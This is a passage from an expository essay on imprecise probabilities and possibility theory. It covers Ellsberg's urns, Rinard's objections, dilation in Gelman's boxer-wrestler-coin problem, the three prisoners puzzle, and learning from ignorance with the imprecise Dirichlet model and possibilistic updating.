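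The theorem assumes that every ticket has a single value and that all tickets can be ranked, so it doesn't apply to maximality. It also doesn't guarantee consistency when ignorance and known chances occur together. Giang (2016) reports in *Subjective foundation of possibility theory* that the order in which the two are resolved then matters, even if they are independent.

Suppose a fair coin decides whether a ticket for the unknown urn pays on red or on black. Whatever colour is drawn, the coin matches it with probability 1/2, so the ticket has an expected payoff of 50 for every mix of balls. Once the coin has landed, the ticket is an ordinary bet on one colour, and its lower expectation is 0. A person who follows the worst-case rule can therefore value the ticket at 50 before the toss while knowing that they will value it at 0 afterwards, however the coin lands. This is a real drawback of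 preferring the known urn, because a coin toss turns a bet on the unknown urn into an even chance.

### Rinard's two urns

Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, objects to the interval from 0 to 1 without relying on bets. In her example, one urn contains only green marbles, and nothing is known about the colours in a second, the mystery urn. We should surely be more confident of drawing green from the all-green urn than from the mystery urn. On a common reading of credal sets, a person is definitely more confident of one event than another only if every distribution in the set gives it a higher probability. But the set of all distributions includes some that make green certain in the mystery urn as well, so on this reading we are not definitely more confident of drawing green from the all-green urn.

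Excluding probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 does not help. Rinard adds an urn with a million marbles, all but one of them green. The chance of drawing green from it is 0.999999, but the credal set for the mystery urn still contains higher probabilities of green. She also shares Benétreau-Dupin's objection that data may never narrow the interval.

One reply compares pairs of lower and upper probabilities. In an ordering that Giang uses, one event is at least as plausible as another if its lower and upper probabilities are both at least as high. Green has the pair (1, 1) in the all-green urn and (0, 1) in the mystery urn, so the ordering correctly ranks the all-green urn higher. But it does not rank the urn with one non-green marble above the mystery urn, because green's probability in that urn, 0.999999, is below its upper probability of 1 in the mystery urn.

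A better reply is that confidence, in the sense of support, corresponds to the lower probability. The lower probability of green is 0.999999 for the nearly green urn and 0 for the mystery urn, which fits Rinard's judgement that we should be nowhere near certain of green in the mystery urn. A person who follows the worst-case rule would also much rather have a ticket for the nearly green urn. But lower probability alone does not distinguish ignorance from disbelief, as Norton complained, so defenders of this reply must give up the idea that one scale of confidence covers every comparison. Rinard limits her conclusion to the common reading of credal sets, and her argument seems to succeed against that reading.

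The alternatives also have difficulties. Elkin (2017), in *Imprecise Probability in Epistemology*, points out that equal probabilities over more than two outcomes express disbelief in each of them. With ten possible colours, green would have a probability of 0.1 and "not green" 0.9. Rinard thinks that any exact limits for a narrower interval would be arbitrary, but suggests that 0.00001 and 0.99999 could be a correct but incomplete description. No single contour can express even these limits, because it requires either a lower limit of 0 or an upper limit of 1.

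### Thirty red balls and sixty black or yellow

A single contour cannot represent Ellsberg's most famous urn either, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people prefer a ticket on red to one on black, but prefer a ticket on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow".

No single distribution is consistent with both preferences. If red is more probable than black, adding the probability of yellow to both cannot reverse the order. The preferences also violate the sure-thing principle of the statistician Leonard Savage, which says that a payoff common to two options should not affect the choice between them. Within each pair, the two tickets pay the same if the ball is yellow. Yet Savage was among those Ellsberg questioned who kept these preferences after reflection.

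The worst-case rule explains the preferences if the credal set contains every distribution that gives red a probability of 1/3. Dubois likewise attributes them to pessimism, which makes people imagine a different mix for each ticket. They imagine no black balls when judging the ticket on black, which is then worth nothing, and no yellow balls when judging the ticket on "red or yellow", which then pays only on red.

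The upper probabilities in this set are 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black. "Red or black" has an upper probability of 1, because there may be no yellow balls. A maxitive measure would give it only 2/3, the larger of the two values, so no contour has exactly this credal set. Any contour whose credal set includes all these distributions must be at least as high for every color as one of the two contours below.

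| Lower expectation of a ticket on | Red | Black | Red or yellow | Black or yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All distributions with probability 1/3 for red | 33.3 | 0 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| Contour: red 1/3, black 1, yellow 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 66.7 |
| Contour: red 1, black 2/3, yellow 2/3 | 33.3 | 0 | 33.3 | 0 |

Each contour preserves one of the common preferences and loses the other, and no contour produces both under the worst-case rule. Preferring red to black requires red to have positive necessity, and preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" requires "black or yellow" to have positive necessity. These two events are complements, so at least one has possibility 1, which means the other has necessity 0.

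Together, the two contours can represent the urn. One restricts the probability of red to 1/3 or less and the other to 1/3 or more, so the distributions that belong to both credal sets are exactly those that fit the urn.

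## A coin toss and a fight of unknown outcome: combining known chances with ignorance

The urn with 30 red balls combines a known chance with an unknown mix of colours. *The Boxer, the Wrestler, and the Coin Flip* (Gelman, 2006) shows how hard it can be to keep the two apart once new information links them. In its example, the world's greatest boxer fights the world's greatest wrestler, and we have no idea who will win. Somebody also tosses a fair coin. A witness to both then tells us only that either the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the wrestler won.

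Heads and a win for the boxer are now the same event, so they must have the same probability. Before the report, heads had a probability of exactly 1/2, while a win for the boxer could have had any probability from 0 to 1, so at least one of these has to change.

### Three answers

A Bayesian with a single prior might give the boxer a probability of 1/2 and treat the fight and the coin as independent. Each of the four combinations of results then has probability 1/4. The report rules out two of them and leaves the other two equally probable, so heads and the boxer both have probability 1/2. The coin keeps its known chance, but only because the Bayesian has treated the fight as a second coin. If the boxer's prior probability is q, then

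P(heads, given agreement) = ½q / (½q + ½(1 − q)) = q.

Someone who was 90% sure of the boxer therefore becomes 90% sure of heads.

Someone ignorant about the fight can instead use a credal set with one distribution for every q from 0 to 1. The usual way to update such a set is to condition each distribution separately, then report the smallest and largest results. Here each distribution gives heads a probability of q, so the probability of heads widens from exactly 1/2 to the whole interval from 0 to 1. If the witness had said that the coin and the fight disagreed, each distribution would have given heads a probability of 1 − q, and the interval would have been the same. Statisticians call it dilation when a probability interval widens whichever outcome we observe.

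In his paper, Gelman complains that this step "degrades our inference about the coin flip". Gelman (2011), in *The boxer, the wrestler, and the coin flip, again*, reports that a reader, Mike Grosskopf, did not see why the coin had to take on the fight's whole range of probabilities. It does because the report that the two agree is no evidence about the fight. If the coin is independent of the fight, the two agree with probability 1/2 whoever wins, so under each distribution the boxer's probability of winning stays at q. Given the report, the coin lands heads exactly when the boxer wins, so heads must also have probability q.

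The third answer uses the statistician Arthur Dempster's rule, which works with weights on sets of states. Because the coin is fair, the sets {heads and boxer, heads and wrestler} and {tails and boxer, tails and wrestler} each have a weight of 0.5, and nothing determines how to divide either weight within its set. Dempster's rule removes the states that the report excludes, leaving 0.5 on {heads and boxer} and 0.5 on {tails and wrestler}. If a set had lost all its states, the rule would have dropped its weight and rescaled the rest. Heads now has a probability of exactly 1/2, and so does a win for the boxer.

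| | Heads | Boxer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 1/2 | 0 to 1 |
| Single prior, with 1/2 for the boxer | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Conditioning member by member | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Dempster's rule | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Dempster's rule leaves the coin's probability at 1/2, but it also replaces our ignorance about the fight with a probability of 1/2. It would have done the same if the witness had reported disagreement. Gong and Meng call this contraction in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2021), and they find it as unsettling as dilation because it is "as if some knowledge is created out of thin air". If either report would justify a probability of 1/2 for the fight, we could have adopted that probability before the witness spoke.

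### Where independence matters

The calculation with q multiplies the coin's probability by the boxer's, which assumes independence, but dilation also occurs without that assumption. Suppose we allow every joint distribution under which the coin is fair. Let a be the probability of heads and a win for the boxer, and d the probability of tails and a win for the wrestler. Each can be anything from 0 to 1/2, except that we exclude a = d = 0, which makes agreement impossible. The probability of heads given agreement is a/(a + d), which again takes every value from 0 to 1.

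An unknown link between the coin and the fight is not enough to cause it either. Suppose we know that the boxer wins with probability 0.7 but not how the fight is related to the coin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives the limits that two known probabilities place on their joint event, and here they confine a to between 0.2 and 0.5, with d = a − 0.2. The probability of heads then lies between 0.625 and 1 after a report of agreement, and between 0 and 0.375 after a report of disagreement. Both reports make the probability less precise, but they move it in opposite directions, and neither interval contains the original 1/2. If the boxer's known probability of winning is 1/2, a = d and the probability of heads stays at exactly 1/2.

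Dilation requires that the report raise the probability of heads under some distributions in the set and lower it under others. Agreement is evidence for heads if q is above 1/2, evidence against heads if q is below 1/2, and irrelevant if q = 1/2. Gong and Meng cite a theorem of Seidenfeld and Wasserman that dilation can occur only if some distribution in the set makes the event independent of what we learn. In Gelman's problem, this is the distribution with q = 1/2.

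Dempster's answer depends much more on leaving the relation open. His rule calculates the upper probability of heads as

(largest probability of heads and boxer) / (largest probability of agreement) = 0.5 / 1.

The even chance for the fight comes from the one joint distribution in which the boxer wins exactly when the coin lands heads, because only then does agreement have probability 1. If we required independence, the largest probability of agreement would be 1/2, and the same ratio would be 1 instead of 1/2.

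### White's painted coin

Roger White published a similar puzzle in 2010 as an argument against imprecise probabilities. In *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, Topey retells it with Jack, who knows whether some claim p is true, and Mark, who has no idea. Jack paints over a fair coin, writes "p" on one side and "not p" on the other, and tells Mark that the true statement is on the heads side. He tosses the coin and it lands with "p" facing up. Mark now knows that the coin landed heads if and only if p is true. If he conditions each member of his credal set on this, his probability of heads widens from 1/2 to the interval from 0 to 1. The same would have happened if "not p" had landed facing up.

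White's objection relies on van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, roughly the principle that if we know what we will rationally believe later, we should believe it now. Before the toss, Mark knows that he will end up with the widest possible interval for heads. By Reflection he should already have that interval, which is absurd for a coin he knows to be fair. A defender of imprecise probabilities cannot avoid the problem by moving p to 1/2 instead, as Dempster's rule would, because Mark would know about that move in advance and so, by Reflection, should have started at 1/2.

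The philosopher James Joyce accepts the dilation, which he considers "entirely unavoidable" for anyone who allows imprecise probabilities, but he denies that Mark ends in the same state either way. For example, the distribution that gives p a probability of 0.9 gives heads a probability of 0.9 if "p" lands up and 0.1 if "not p" does. The two results are equally probable beforehand, so the expected later probability of heads is 0.5, as Reflection requires. The same is true of every distribution in the set. The two later intervals are the same only because an interval does not record which distribution gives which value.

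Topey replies that this difference concerns how heads is related to p, not how confident Mark is of heads. People with precise probabilities apply Reflection to a single proposition even when their other beliefs will depend on what they learn. This is a fair objection to the idea that any difference between two later states prevents Reflection from applying. But the difference Joyce describes can affect what Mark should do. Suppose he holds two tickets, one paying 100 on heads and the other paying 100 if p is false. If the coin lands with "p" up, the pair pays exactly 100. If it lands with "not p" up, the pair pays either 200 or nothing. Joyce's answer therefore seems sound for someone whose beliefs are represented by the whole credal set, but it is not available to someone who treats the interval for heads as a complete description of their attitude to heads.

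White also finds it strange that a toss showing "p" should affect Mark's opinion about heads at all, since Mark knows nothing about p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the side facing up is irrelevant only to someone who gives p a probability of exactly 1/2. People with different precise probabilities for p would all start with 1/2 for heads and would reasonably disagree about heads after the toss. The same entry reports a reply by Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum that learning an "if and only if" statement gives surprising results with precise probabilities too, as when the person who was 90% sure the boxer would win became 90% sure of heads.

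### Paying not to know

These replies explain why dilation occurs, but dilation can still lead to bad decisions. Suppose we hold a ticket that pays 100 on heads and follow the worst-case rule. The ticket is worth 50 before the witness speaks and 0 afterwards, whatever the witness says. We would then sell it for 1. But if we had used the same rule to plan in advance, we would have chosen to keep the ticket in both cases, since that plan has an expected payoff of 50 under every distribution.

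*When Ignorance is Bliss* describes the consequences of dilation for decisions as severe, and notes that someone who conditions a single distribution cannot be inconsistent over time in this way. The statistician I. J. Good proved a related result in 1967, roughly that free information never has a negative expected value for such a person. Under dilation, someone who follows the worst-case rule would give up almost 50 to avoid hearing the witness. This illustrates Elga's complaint that the rule can require people to pay to avoid relevant information.

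Gong and Meng think that how much dilation matters depends on what the interval is for. If its ends are buying and selling prices, a wider interval only keeps a person out of some bets. If it is meant to describe what a person has learned, an interval that is sure to widen is a poor result. They still regard dilation as a useful warning that the model is missing information, here how probable the boxer's win is or whether the fight's outcome is related to the coin toss.

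### Other rules and their failures

Others blame how the set is updated. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) treats dilation as a fault of ordinary credal sets and proposes a model with several levels of confidence, an elaboration of second-order distributions. Dilation still occurs at the model's lower levels, and the argument that the highest level effectively avoids it relies partly on a conjecture.

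Gong and Meng compare member-by-member conditioning with Dempster's rule and the geometric rule, which keeps only the weights whose sets lie entirely within the reported event. Neither set in Gelman's problem does, so the geometric rule gives no answer there. The rules all give different answers to the three prisoners puzzle.

One of the prisoners A, B and C, chosen at random, will receive parole, and the other two will be executed. A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will be executed, and the guard truthfully names B. If C is to be paroled, the guard had to name B. If A is to be paroled, the guard could name either B or C, and named B with some unknown probability δ. So

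P(A lives, given that the guard names B) = (δ/3) / (δ/3 + 1/3) = δ/(1 + δ).

As δ runs from 0 to 1, this runs from 0 to 1/2, so A's original probability of 1/3 dilates. Dempster's rule gives 1/2, as if the guard always names B when free to choose. The geometric rule gives 0, as if the guard never does. By symmetry, each rule gives A the same result if the guard names C. But a guard who is free to choose between B and C can neither always name both nor always avoid both, so each rule's two answers rest on contradictory assumptions.

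Such an update causes a sure loss. A ticket that pays 100 if A lives is worth 33.3 to A before the guard speaks, so A would sell it for 40. Afterwards, the ticket is worth 50 under Dempster's rule, so A would buy it back for 45 and lose 5 whichever name the guard gives. Conditioning member by member never causes a sure loss or a contraction, because each distribution's original probability is an average of its conditional probabilities. The new intervals therefore cannot all lie above the old one, all lie below it, or all fall strictly inside it.

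The second example in Gong and Meng's comparison is an imaginary election poll with missing answers. Of the respondents, 40% state both their party and whether they will vote for Clinton or Trump, 20% state only their party, 20% state only their vote, and 20% state neither. Clinton's share is then between 0.3 and 0.7. The table shows how each rule changes this interval when we learn a voter's party. Each rule gives the same result for both parties.

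| | Prisoner A lives | Voter supports Clinton |
|---|---|---|
| Before the information | 1/3 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| Conditioning member by member | 0 to 1/2 | 0.17 to 0.83 |
| Dempster's rule | 1/2 | 0.29 to 0.71 |
| Geometric rule | 0 | 0.33 to 0.67 |

Member-by-member conditioning always gives the widest interval of the three rules, so it is the most prone to dilation. Gong and Meng also prove that, for a report with two possible outcomes, the geometric rule contracts an interval whenever Dempster's rule dilates it, and vice versa. Member-by-member conditioning also never narrows an interval that runs from 0 to 1, as Benétreau-Dupin complained.

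A wide interval can still settle a decision. If A is offered the chance to exchange fates with C after the guard names B, A should accept. A's probability of living is at most 1/2 and C's is at least 1/2, so the exchange cannot lower A's probability of living under any distribution in the set.

Gong and Meng think the right rule varies from case to case, and that in Gelman's problem it depends on what the witness meant. If the witness happened to see two results that agreed, we know nothing about why they agreed, and the interval from 0 to 1 makes sense. If the witness knew that the coin decides the fight, the fight has even odds and Dempster's answer is right. This account is persuasive, but in the second case we have learned how the coin and the fight are connected, so it might be clearer to say that we replaced the original credal set than that we conditioned it on a report of agreement.

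### Adding a quantity about which nothing is known

A contour cannot represent the fair coin in Gelman's problem, just as it could not represent the fair die. When a contour does describe the first quantity, adding an unknown second one is simple. Suppose the manager with the triangular contour for the cost of a repair also wants to consider how many days it will take, about which she knows nothing. Martin and colleagues extend the contour by ignoring the new quantity:

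π⁺(cost, days) = π(cost).

A cost of 9 has possibility 1/6 for any number of days. Taking the maximum over the number of days recovers the triangular contour for the cost. Taking the maximum over the cost gives every number of days a possibility of 1, which is the vacuous contour.

The extended contour also doesn't constrain the relation between the two quantities. The possibility of any joint event equals the possibility of the set of costs that occur in it. A joint distribution is therefore in the new credal set if and only if its marginal distribution of costs was in the old one. In some of these joint distributions expensive repairs are slow, in some they are quick, and in some the two quantities are independent.

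The common probabilistic alternative is to give each unknown quantity a diffuse distribution and multiply the distributions, which assumes that learning one quantity tells us nothing about the others. With many quantities, this assumption becomes very informative. Suppose we know only that each of 100 quantities lies between 0 and 10. If we multiply uniform distributions for them, their average lies between 4 and 6 with probability above 0.999. Under the constant contour, every average from 0 to 10 has possibility 1. A Bayesian can avoid the near-certainty by choosing a joint distribution in which the quantities are dependent, but ignorance does not determine how strong the dependence should be.

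A weakness of the extension is that it cannot record that two quantities are known to be independent. Houssineau calls two quantities independent if their joint contour is the product of their separate contours. When one of the separate contours is constant at 1, this product equals the extended contour, so the joint contour is the same whether the quantities are known to be independent or their relation is unknown.

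### Starting from a constant contour

Houssineau claims that possibilistic updating produces no dilation when it starts from a constant contour. By dilation he means a rise in a contour's values. His rule multiplies the possibility of each alternative by its likelihood, then divides by the largest product. Suppose the boxer starts with possibility 1 and the wrestler with 0.2, and we then find evidence that is nine times as probable if the wrestler won. The relative products are 1 and 1.8, so the boxer's possibility falls to 0.56 and the wrestler's rises to 1. Such rises occur when the data conflict with the prior contour. They cannot occur from a constant contour, because every value is already 1, the maximum.

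The claim is true, but it does not prevent the dilation in Gelman's problem. His combination of contours and probabilities can represent both the fight and the fair coin. Suppose the winner is fixed but unknown, with possibility 1 for each fighter, and the coin is random. An event's upper probability is then the larger of two products, each a fighter's possibility times the event's probability if that fighter wins. Before the report, heads and tails each have upper probability 1/2. A report of agreement has probability 1/2 whoever wins, so both fighters keep possibility 1. But heads is now certain if the boxer won, and tails is certain if the wrestler won. Both upper probabilities therefore rise to 1, and the coin's interval widens from exactly 1/2 to the range from 0 to 1, although no value of the contour has risen.

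Houssineau mentions Gelman's problem among the "paradoxes" that his framework addresses, and the framework offers a second model, in which the coin is tossed first and the winner may depend on the result in an unknown way. Combining this model with the report amounts to applying Dempster's rule, so heads and a win for the boxer each have probability exactly 1/2. The two models give the same answers as Gong and Meng's two readings of the witness, and a constant contour for the fight does not determine which model to use.

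## A bag of coloured marbles: learning that starts from ignorance

The witness in Gelman's problem gave a single report, but in most inquiries evidence keeps arriving, and people who start out ignorant expect to learn from it. Walley (1996) studied this kind of learning with a bag of coloured marbles whose contents are completely unknown. Someone repeatedly shakes the bag, draws a marble, notes its colour and puts it back. In Walley's data, one of six draws was red. Suppose instead that three of the first ten draws were red. What is the probability that the next marble will be red?

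Most people would say about 0.3, and they would be more confident in that figure after 300 red marbles in 1000 draws. This behaviour is surprisingly hard to get from a representation of complete ignorance.

### Why the interval stays at 0 to 1

Let θ be the share of red marbles in the bag, which is also the probability of red on each draw. The credal set of a person who knows nothing about θ contains every prior distribution for it, including a point mass on 0.99. Three red marbles in ten draws would be extremely improbable if θ were 0.99, but this prior gives no probability to other values, so conditioning cannot shift it towards them. It still gives red a probability of 0.99 on the next draw, and a point mass on 0.01 still gives red 0.01. Among the point masses, the draws rule out only those on 0 and 1, since the bag contains both red marbles and others. Point masses arbitrarily close to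 0 and 1 remain, so the lower and upper probabilities of red are still 0 and 1, a result philosophers call inertia.

Excluding point masses does not help, because some of the remaining priors behave like a record of 10,000 earlier draws, 9,900 of them red. Adding the ten real draws to that record gives red a probability of 9,903/10,010, or 0.989. A million real draws would bring that probability close to 0.3, but the set also contains priors that behave like a trillion earlier draws. However much data we collect, it will barely change some of the priors in the set.

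A calculation by Rinard, which Elkin reproduces, shows the same thing for two hypotheses. The evidence is certain if the first hypothesis is true and has probability 1/10 if the second is true. A prior probability p for the first hypothesis then becomes

p / (0.1 + 0.9p).

This turns 0.5 into 0.91 and 0.01 into 0.09. Every probability strictly between 0 and 1 rises, but the set of them stays the same, because each number between 0 and 1 is the updated version of some smaller one. A person with this set can therefore say that the evidence favours the first hypothesis, but can never say that the first hypothesis is more probable than the second, however often they repeat the observation.

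Many critics regard inertia as the main objection to the set of all distributions. A person has a great deal to learn about an untested coin, which was one reason for distinguishing it from a coin tossed a million times. But if the set of all distributions represents their state of knowledge, and they condition each member on the tosses they observe, they learn nothing about the next toss.

Leaving out the stubborn priors, the obvious remedy, conflicts with a common reason for using credal sets. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, discusses people who include every distribution compatible with their evidence. A person without evidence has no grounds for leaving any out. Peden, in *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability*, describes the result as a dilemma for evidentialism, the view that beliefs should reflect only the evidence. We seem to have to either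 give too little weight to almost every type of evidence or give up evidentialism.

Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that inertia is not an issue for a large class of credal sets. This is correct, but the class cannot include the set of all distributions. Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, looks for a solution in constraints on a credal set as a whole. Elkin still starts from the extreme probabilities but changes the updating rule. After new evidence, a person drops the probabilities that it makes implausible and adds those that it makes plausible. For example, someone who learns that a coin is fair moves straight to 1/2. Elkin admits that he knows of no precise rule for finding the plausible probabilities in general, and evidence such as ten draws from a bag would require one.

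### What a uniform prior learns

A single prior has no trouble learning. The usual choice here is uniform over all the ways of dividing the bag among k colours. It behaves like k imaginary earlier draws, one of each colour, so after three red marbles in ten the probability of red is

(3 + 1) / (10 + k) = 4 / (10 + k).

If the list of colours is "red" and "other", this is 0.33. With ten colours on the list it is 0.20, although the ten real draws are the same. The extra colours add imaginary draws, nearly all of which count against red.

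The choice of list can also raise the probability of red. *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) gives the general rule for the case where red covers several entries. If the list is "light red", "dark red" and "other", red receives two of the three imaginary draws, and its probability is 5/13, or 0.38. The probability of red approaches 1 as red is divided more finely, and approaches 0 as the other colours are. Someone who does not know which list to use is therefore left again with the whole interval from 0 to 1.

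This is the problem of the man of unknown country, and more data reduces it without removing it. After 300 red marbles in 1000 draws, the uniform prior gives a probability of 0.300 that the next marble is red if we list two possible colours, and 0.298 if we list ten. The choice of list matters little in the long run, as a Bayesian could reasonably say, but it makes a large difference for small samples. The marbles are also an example of a problem with no natural list, because nobody knows what the possible outcomes are. Walley therefore proposed an invariance principle, under which conclusions should not depend on the list we use to describe the observations and the events of interest.

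J. B. S. Haldane's prior is the only one of the standard priors Bernard reviews that satisfies this principle. It adds no imaginary draws, so it gives red a probability of 3/10 on every list. But it is improper, and it gives the data too much weight. After a single red draw, it would make red certain on the next draw.

### The imprecise Dirichlet model

Walley's solution is to fix the number of imaginary draws and leave their colours open. The priors that behave like imaginary draws are called Dirichlet distributions. Each has a total strength s, which is the number of imaginary draws and need not be whole, and an expected share t for red. If a of n real draws were red, the probability of red on the next draw is

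(a + st) / (n + s).

The imprecise Dirichlet model is the set of all Dirichlet distributions with the same s. Before any draws, the probability of red is t, which can be anything between 0 and 1. Afterwards, the lower and upper probabilities are

a / (n + s) and (a + s) / (n + s).

Counting none of the imaginary marbles as red gives the lower bound, and counting all of them as red gives the upper bound. For three red marbles in ten draws and s = 2, the interval runs from 3/12 to 5/12, or 0.25 to about 0.42. Its width is s/(n + s), so it takes s draws to halve the initial width of 1. With s = 2, the width is about 0.002 after 1000 draws.

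The number of colours does not appear in these formulas, so the interval for red is the same on every list. The model also covers colours that nobody thought of. Purple, for example, has not come up, so its probability now lies between 0 and 2/12.

Statisticians call this starting point near-ignorance because the model puts no restriction on the probability of the next marble's colour but does restrict some other probabilities. With s = 2, for example, the probability that the first two marbles will be either both red or both not red is at least 2/3, even before the first draw. The set of all priors allows this probability to be as low as 1/2, which is its value if exactly half the marbles are red. The model's minimum is higher because, under every prior it includes, the first marble has a fairly strong effect on the prediction for the second.

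That readiness to learn avoids inertia, and it depends entirely on s. Bernard describes the two extremes. As s approaches 0, the model turns into Haldane's prior and a person learns too quickly. As s grows without limit, the model includes every distribution, and "you never learn anything". With s = 100, for example, three red marbles in ten leave an interval from 0.03 to 0.94.

Bernard recommends setting s to 1 or 2, and the best argument for 1 is that it agrees with other methods. In his example, eight of ten trials succeed, and the hypothesis is that the chance of success is at most 1/2. The p-value lies between 0.011 and 0.055, depending on when the experimenter planned to stop and whether results exactly as extreme as the observed one count. With s = 1, the model gives the hypothesis a probability interval from 0.011 to 0.055, regardless of the stopping plan.

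This result is attractive, but it does not follow from ignorance about the bag. Fixing s at 2 rules out every prior that would need more data to shift, including the uniform prior over ten colours, whose prediction of 0.20 lies outside the interval. Choosing s therefore means taking a position on how fast to learn. That position may be sensible, and the model usefully makes it explicit in one number, but critics who call the choice arbitrary are right that nothing in the evidence supports it.

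### Ignorance that evidence can overcome

In *Ignorance and the Expressiveness of Single- and Set-Valued Probability Models of Belief*, Snow (2013) calls the ignorance represented by the set of all probability distributions "invincible", because only learning the truth for certain would end it. He wants to represent "vincible" ignorance, in which a person at first ranks no alternative above another unless logic requires it, but starts to rank them once the evidence is strong enough.

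The simplest way to achieve this is to require a small minimum probability for every alternative. Snow objects that a person then needs stronger evidence when there are more alternatives. With 100 alternatives, the evidence must favour one by a factor of at least 99 before they can call it more probable than not, though a much smaller factor would convince most people.

He therefore uses one credal set for each alternative. In each set, the alternative it favours has a probability of at least some fixed number below 1/2, say 0.1, and the others may have any probability, including 0. A person ranks one alternative above another if the ranking holds for every probability distribution in at least one of the sets. With 0.1 as the fixed number, this happens when the first alternative makes the evidence at least (1 − 0.1)/0.1 = 9 times as probable as the second does, however many alternatives there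 are.

Suppose the share of red marbles is known to be one of the nine values 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9. Drawing three red marbles in ten is about 30 times as probable if the share is 0.3 as if it is 0.7, so a person following Snow would rank 0.3 above 0.7. The same draw is only 2.3 times as probable under 0.3 as under 0.5, which is not enough to rank those two. The minimum of 0.1 is as much a choice as s was, and a minimum of 0.02 would leave even 0.3 and 0.7 unranked.

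Snow's method compares two groups of alternatives that share no members by comparing only the best-supported member of each. A possibility measure treats groups the same way.

### Multiplying by the likelihood and rescaling

Possibilistic updating also compares alternatives by how well they predicted the data. As in the example of the boxer, it multiplies each possibility by the likelihood and rescales:

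new π(θ) = π(θ) × L(θ) / (the supremum of π × L over all shares).

For three red marbles in ten, L(θ) = θ³(1 − θ)⁷. This is largest at θ = 0.3, where it is about 0.00222. If the prior contour is 1 everywhere, the new contour is L(θ)/0.00222, the relative likelihood. For a share of 0.5, L is 0.000977 and the possibility is about 0.44. For a share of 0.7, L is 0.000075 and the possibility is about 0.03.

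The claim that at least half the marbles are red therefore has possibility 0.44, which is the possibility of exactly half being red, the most possible share the claim includes. With 30 red marbles in 100 draws, it would be about 0.0003.

This rule avoids inertia even though the credal set of the constant contour contains every distribution. Conditioning revises each prior separately, without comparing how well the priors predicted the data, so the point mass on 0.7 survives unchanged. The possibilistic rule lowers the possibility of 0.7 to 0.03, because the data are only 3% as probable under that share as under the best-fitting one.

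Comparing alternatives in this way works only if we restrict what they can be. The calculation assumes that the share is fixed and the draws are independent. Suppose we also allow that a hidden mechanism might determine the whole sequence of colours. One such mechanism would produce these ten draws and then a red marble, and another would produce the same ten and then a blue one. Both make the data certain, so both have possibility 1, and the possibility of a share of 0.3 falls to about 0.002. The next marble is then as uncertain as it was at the start. The imprecise Dirichlet model also relies on an assumption, that the order of the draws carries no information, so neither method can learn if it starts from ignorance about everything.

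### From the contour to the next marble

*From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif, 2026) gives a formula for predictions. The upper probability of red on the next draw is the largest value of π(θ) × θ, where θ is the share of red marbles in the bag and π(θ) is the possibility of that share. After three red marbles in ten draws, this is 0.33. The same formula gives an upper probability of 0.71 for a marble that is not red, so the lower probability of red is 1 − 0.71 = 0.29.

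This interval is surprisingly narrow for ten draws, and the result is even more surprising with less data. After a single red draw, the relative likelihood is θ. The upper probability that the next marble is another colour is the largest value of θ(1 − θ), which is 1/4, so red has a lower probability of 0.75. That seems too confident for someone who knew nothing before seeing one marble.

Houssineau concedes that the updated measure is not coherent. In Walley's theory, coherence requires that a person's prices for some tickets never imply a better price for another ticket than the one they state. A ticket that pays 100 on red has an upper expectation of 33.2 under the formula, so the person will not sell it for less. A ticket that pays 200 on red and 100 otherwise has an upper expectation of 130.8. The second ticket is the first plus a sure payment of 100, so selling it for 130.8 amounts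 to selling the first for 30.8, which is below the person's stated price of 33.2.

To make the measure coherent after updating, Houssineau keeps only the shares whose possibility exceeds a cut-off and treats them all alike. With a cut-off of 0.1, the remaining shares run from about 0.07 to 0.63, which is also the interval for the next marble. The prices are now consistent with one another, but the person must choose the cut-off.

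Another coherent option is to treat the relative likelihood as the upper limit of a credal set, as earlier sections did with every contour. The expected shares in that set range from 0.15 to 0.49. This reading needs no cut-off, but it assumes that a relative likelihood is a suitable upper probability, and conditioning the original credal set would not justify that assumption.

| Probability that the next marble is red | No draws | One draw, red | Ten draws, three red |
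|---|---|---|---|
| Every prior, each conditioned | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Uniform prior, two colours | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Uniform prior, ten colours | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Imprecise Dirichlet model, s = 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.33 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.42 |
| Relative likelihood, prediction formula | 0 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.29 to 0.33 |
| Relative likelihood, cut-off of 0.1 | 0 to 1 | 0.10 to 1 | 0.07 to 0.63 |
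| Relative likelihood, as a credal set | 0 to 1 | 0.50 to 1 | 0.15 to 0.49 |

The last three rows start from the same contour, so they differ only in how it is turned into a prediction. The imprecise Dirichlet model seems better for someone who has to bet on the next marble, because its prices are coherent without adjustment. The relative likelihood is more useful for judging which shares remain credible, and it applies to any model with a bounded likelihood.

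### Five axioms for the rule

Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif defend the updating rule without appealing to bets. They describe the evidence by a loss, a number that measures how badly an alternative fits the data, and they require any method of updating a contour to satisfy five axioms:

- Two pieces of evidence have the same effect one after the other as they have together.
- Ruling out some alternatives before the update has the same effect as ruling them out afterwards.
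- If the evidence fits a group of alternatives less well, and fits all the others as before, the group ends up less possible.
- Evidence that fits all alternatives equally well changes nothing.
- Adding the same constant to every loss changes nothing.

They prove that, with at least three alternatives, only one kind of rule satisfies all five. It multiplies the prior contour by exp(−w × loss), where w is a positive number, and rescales the result so that its maximum is 1. If the loss is minus the logarithm of the likelihood, the rule multiplies the prior contour by the likelihood raised to the power w before rescaling. Setting w = 1 gives the rule used above.

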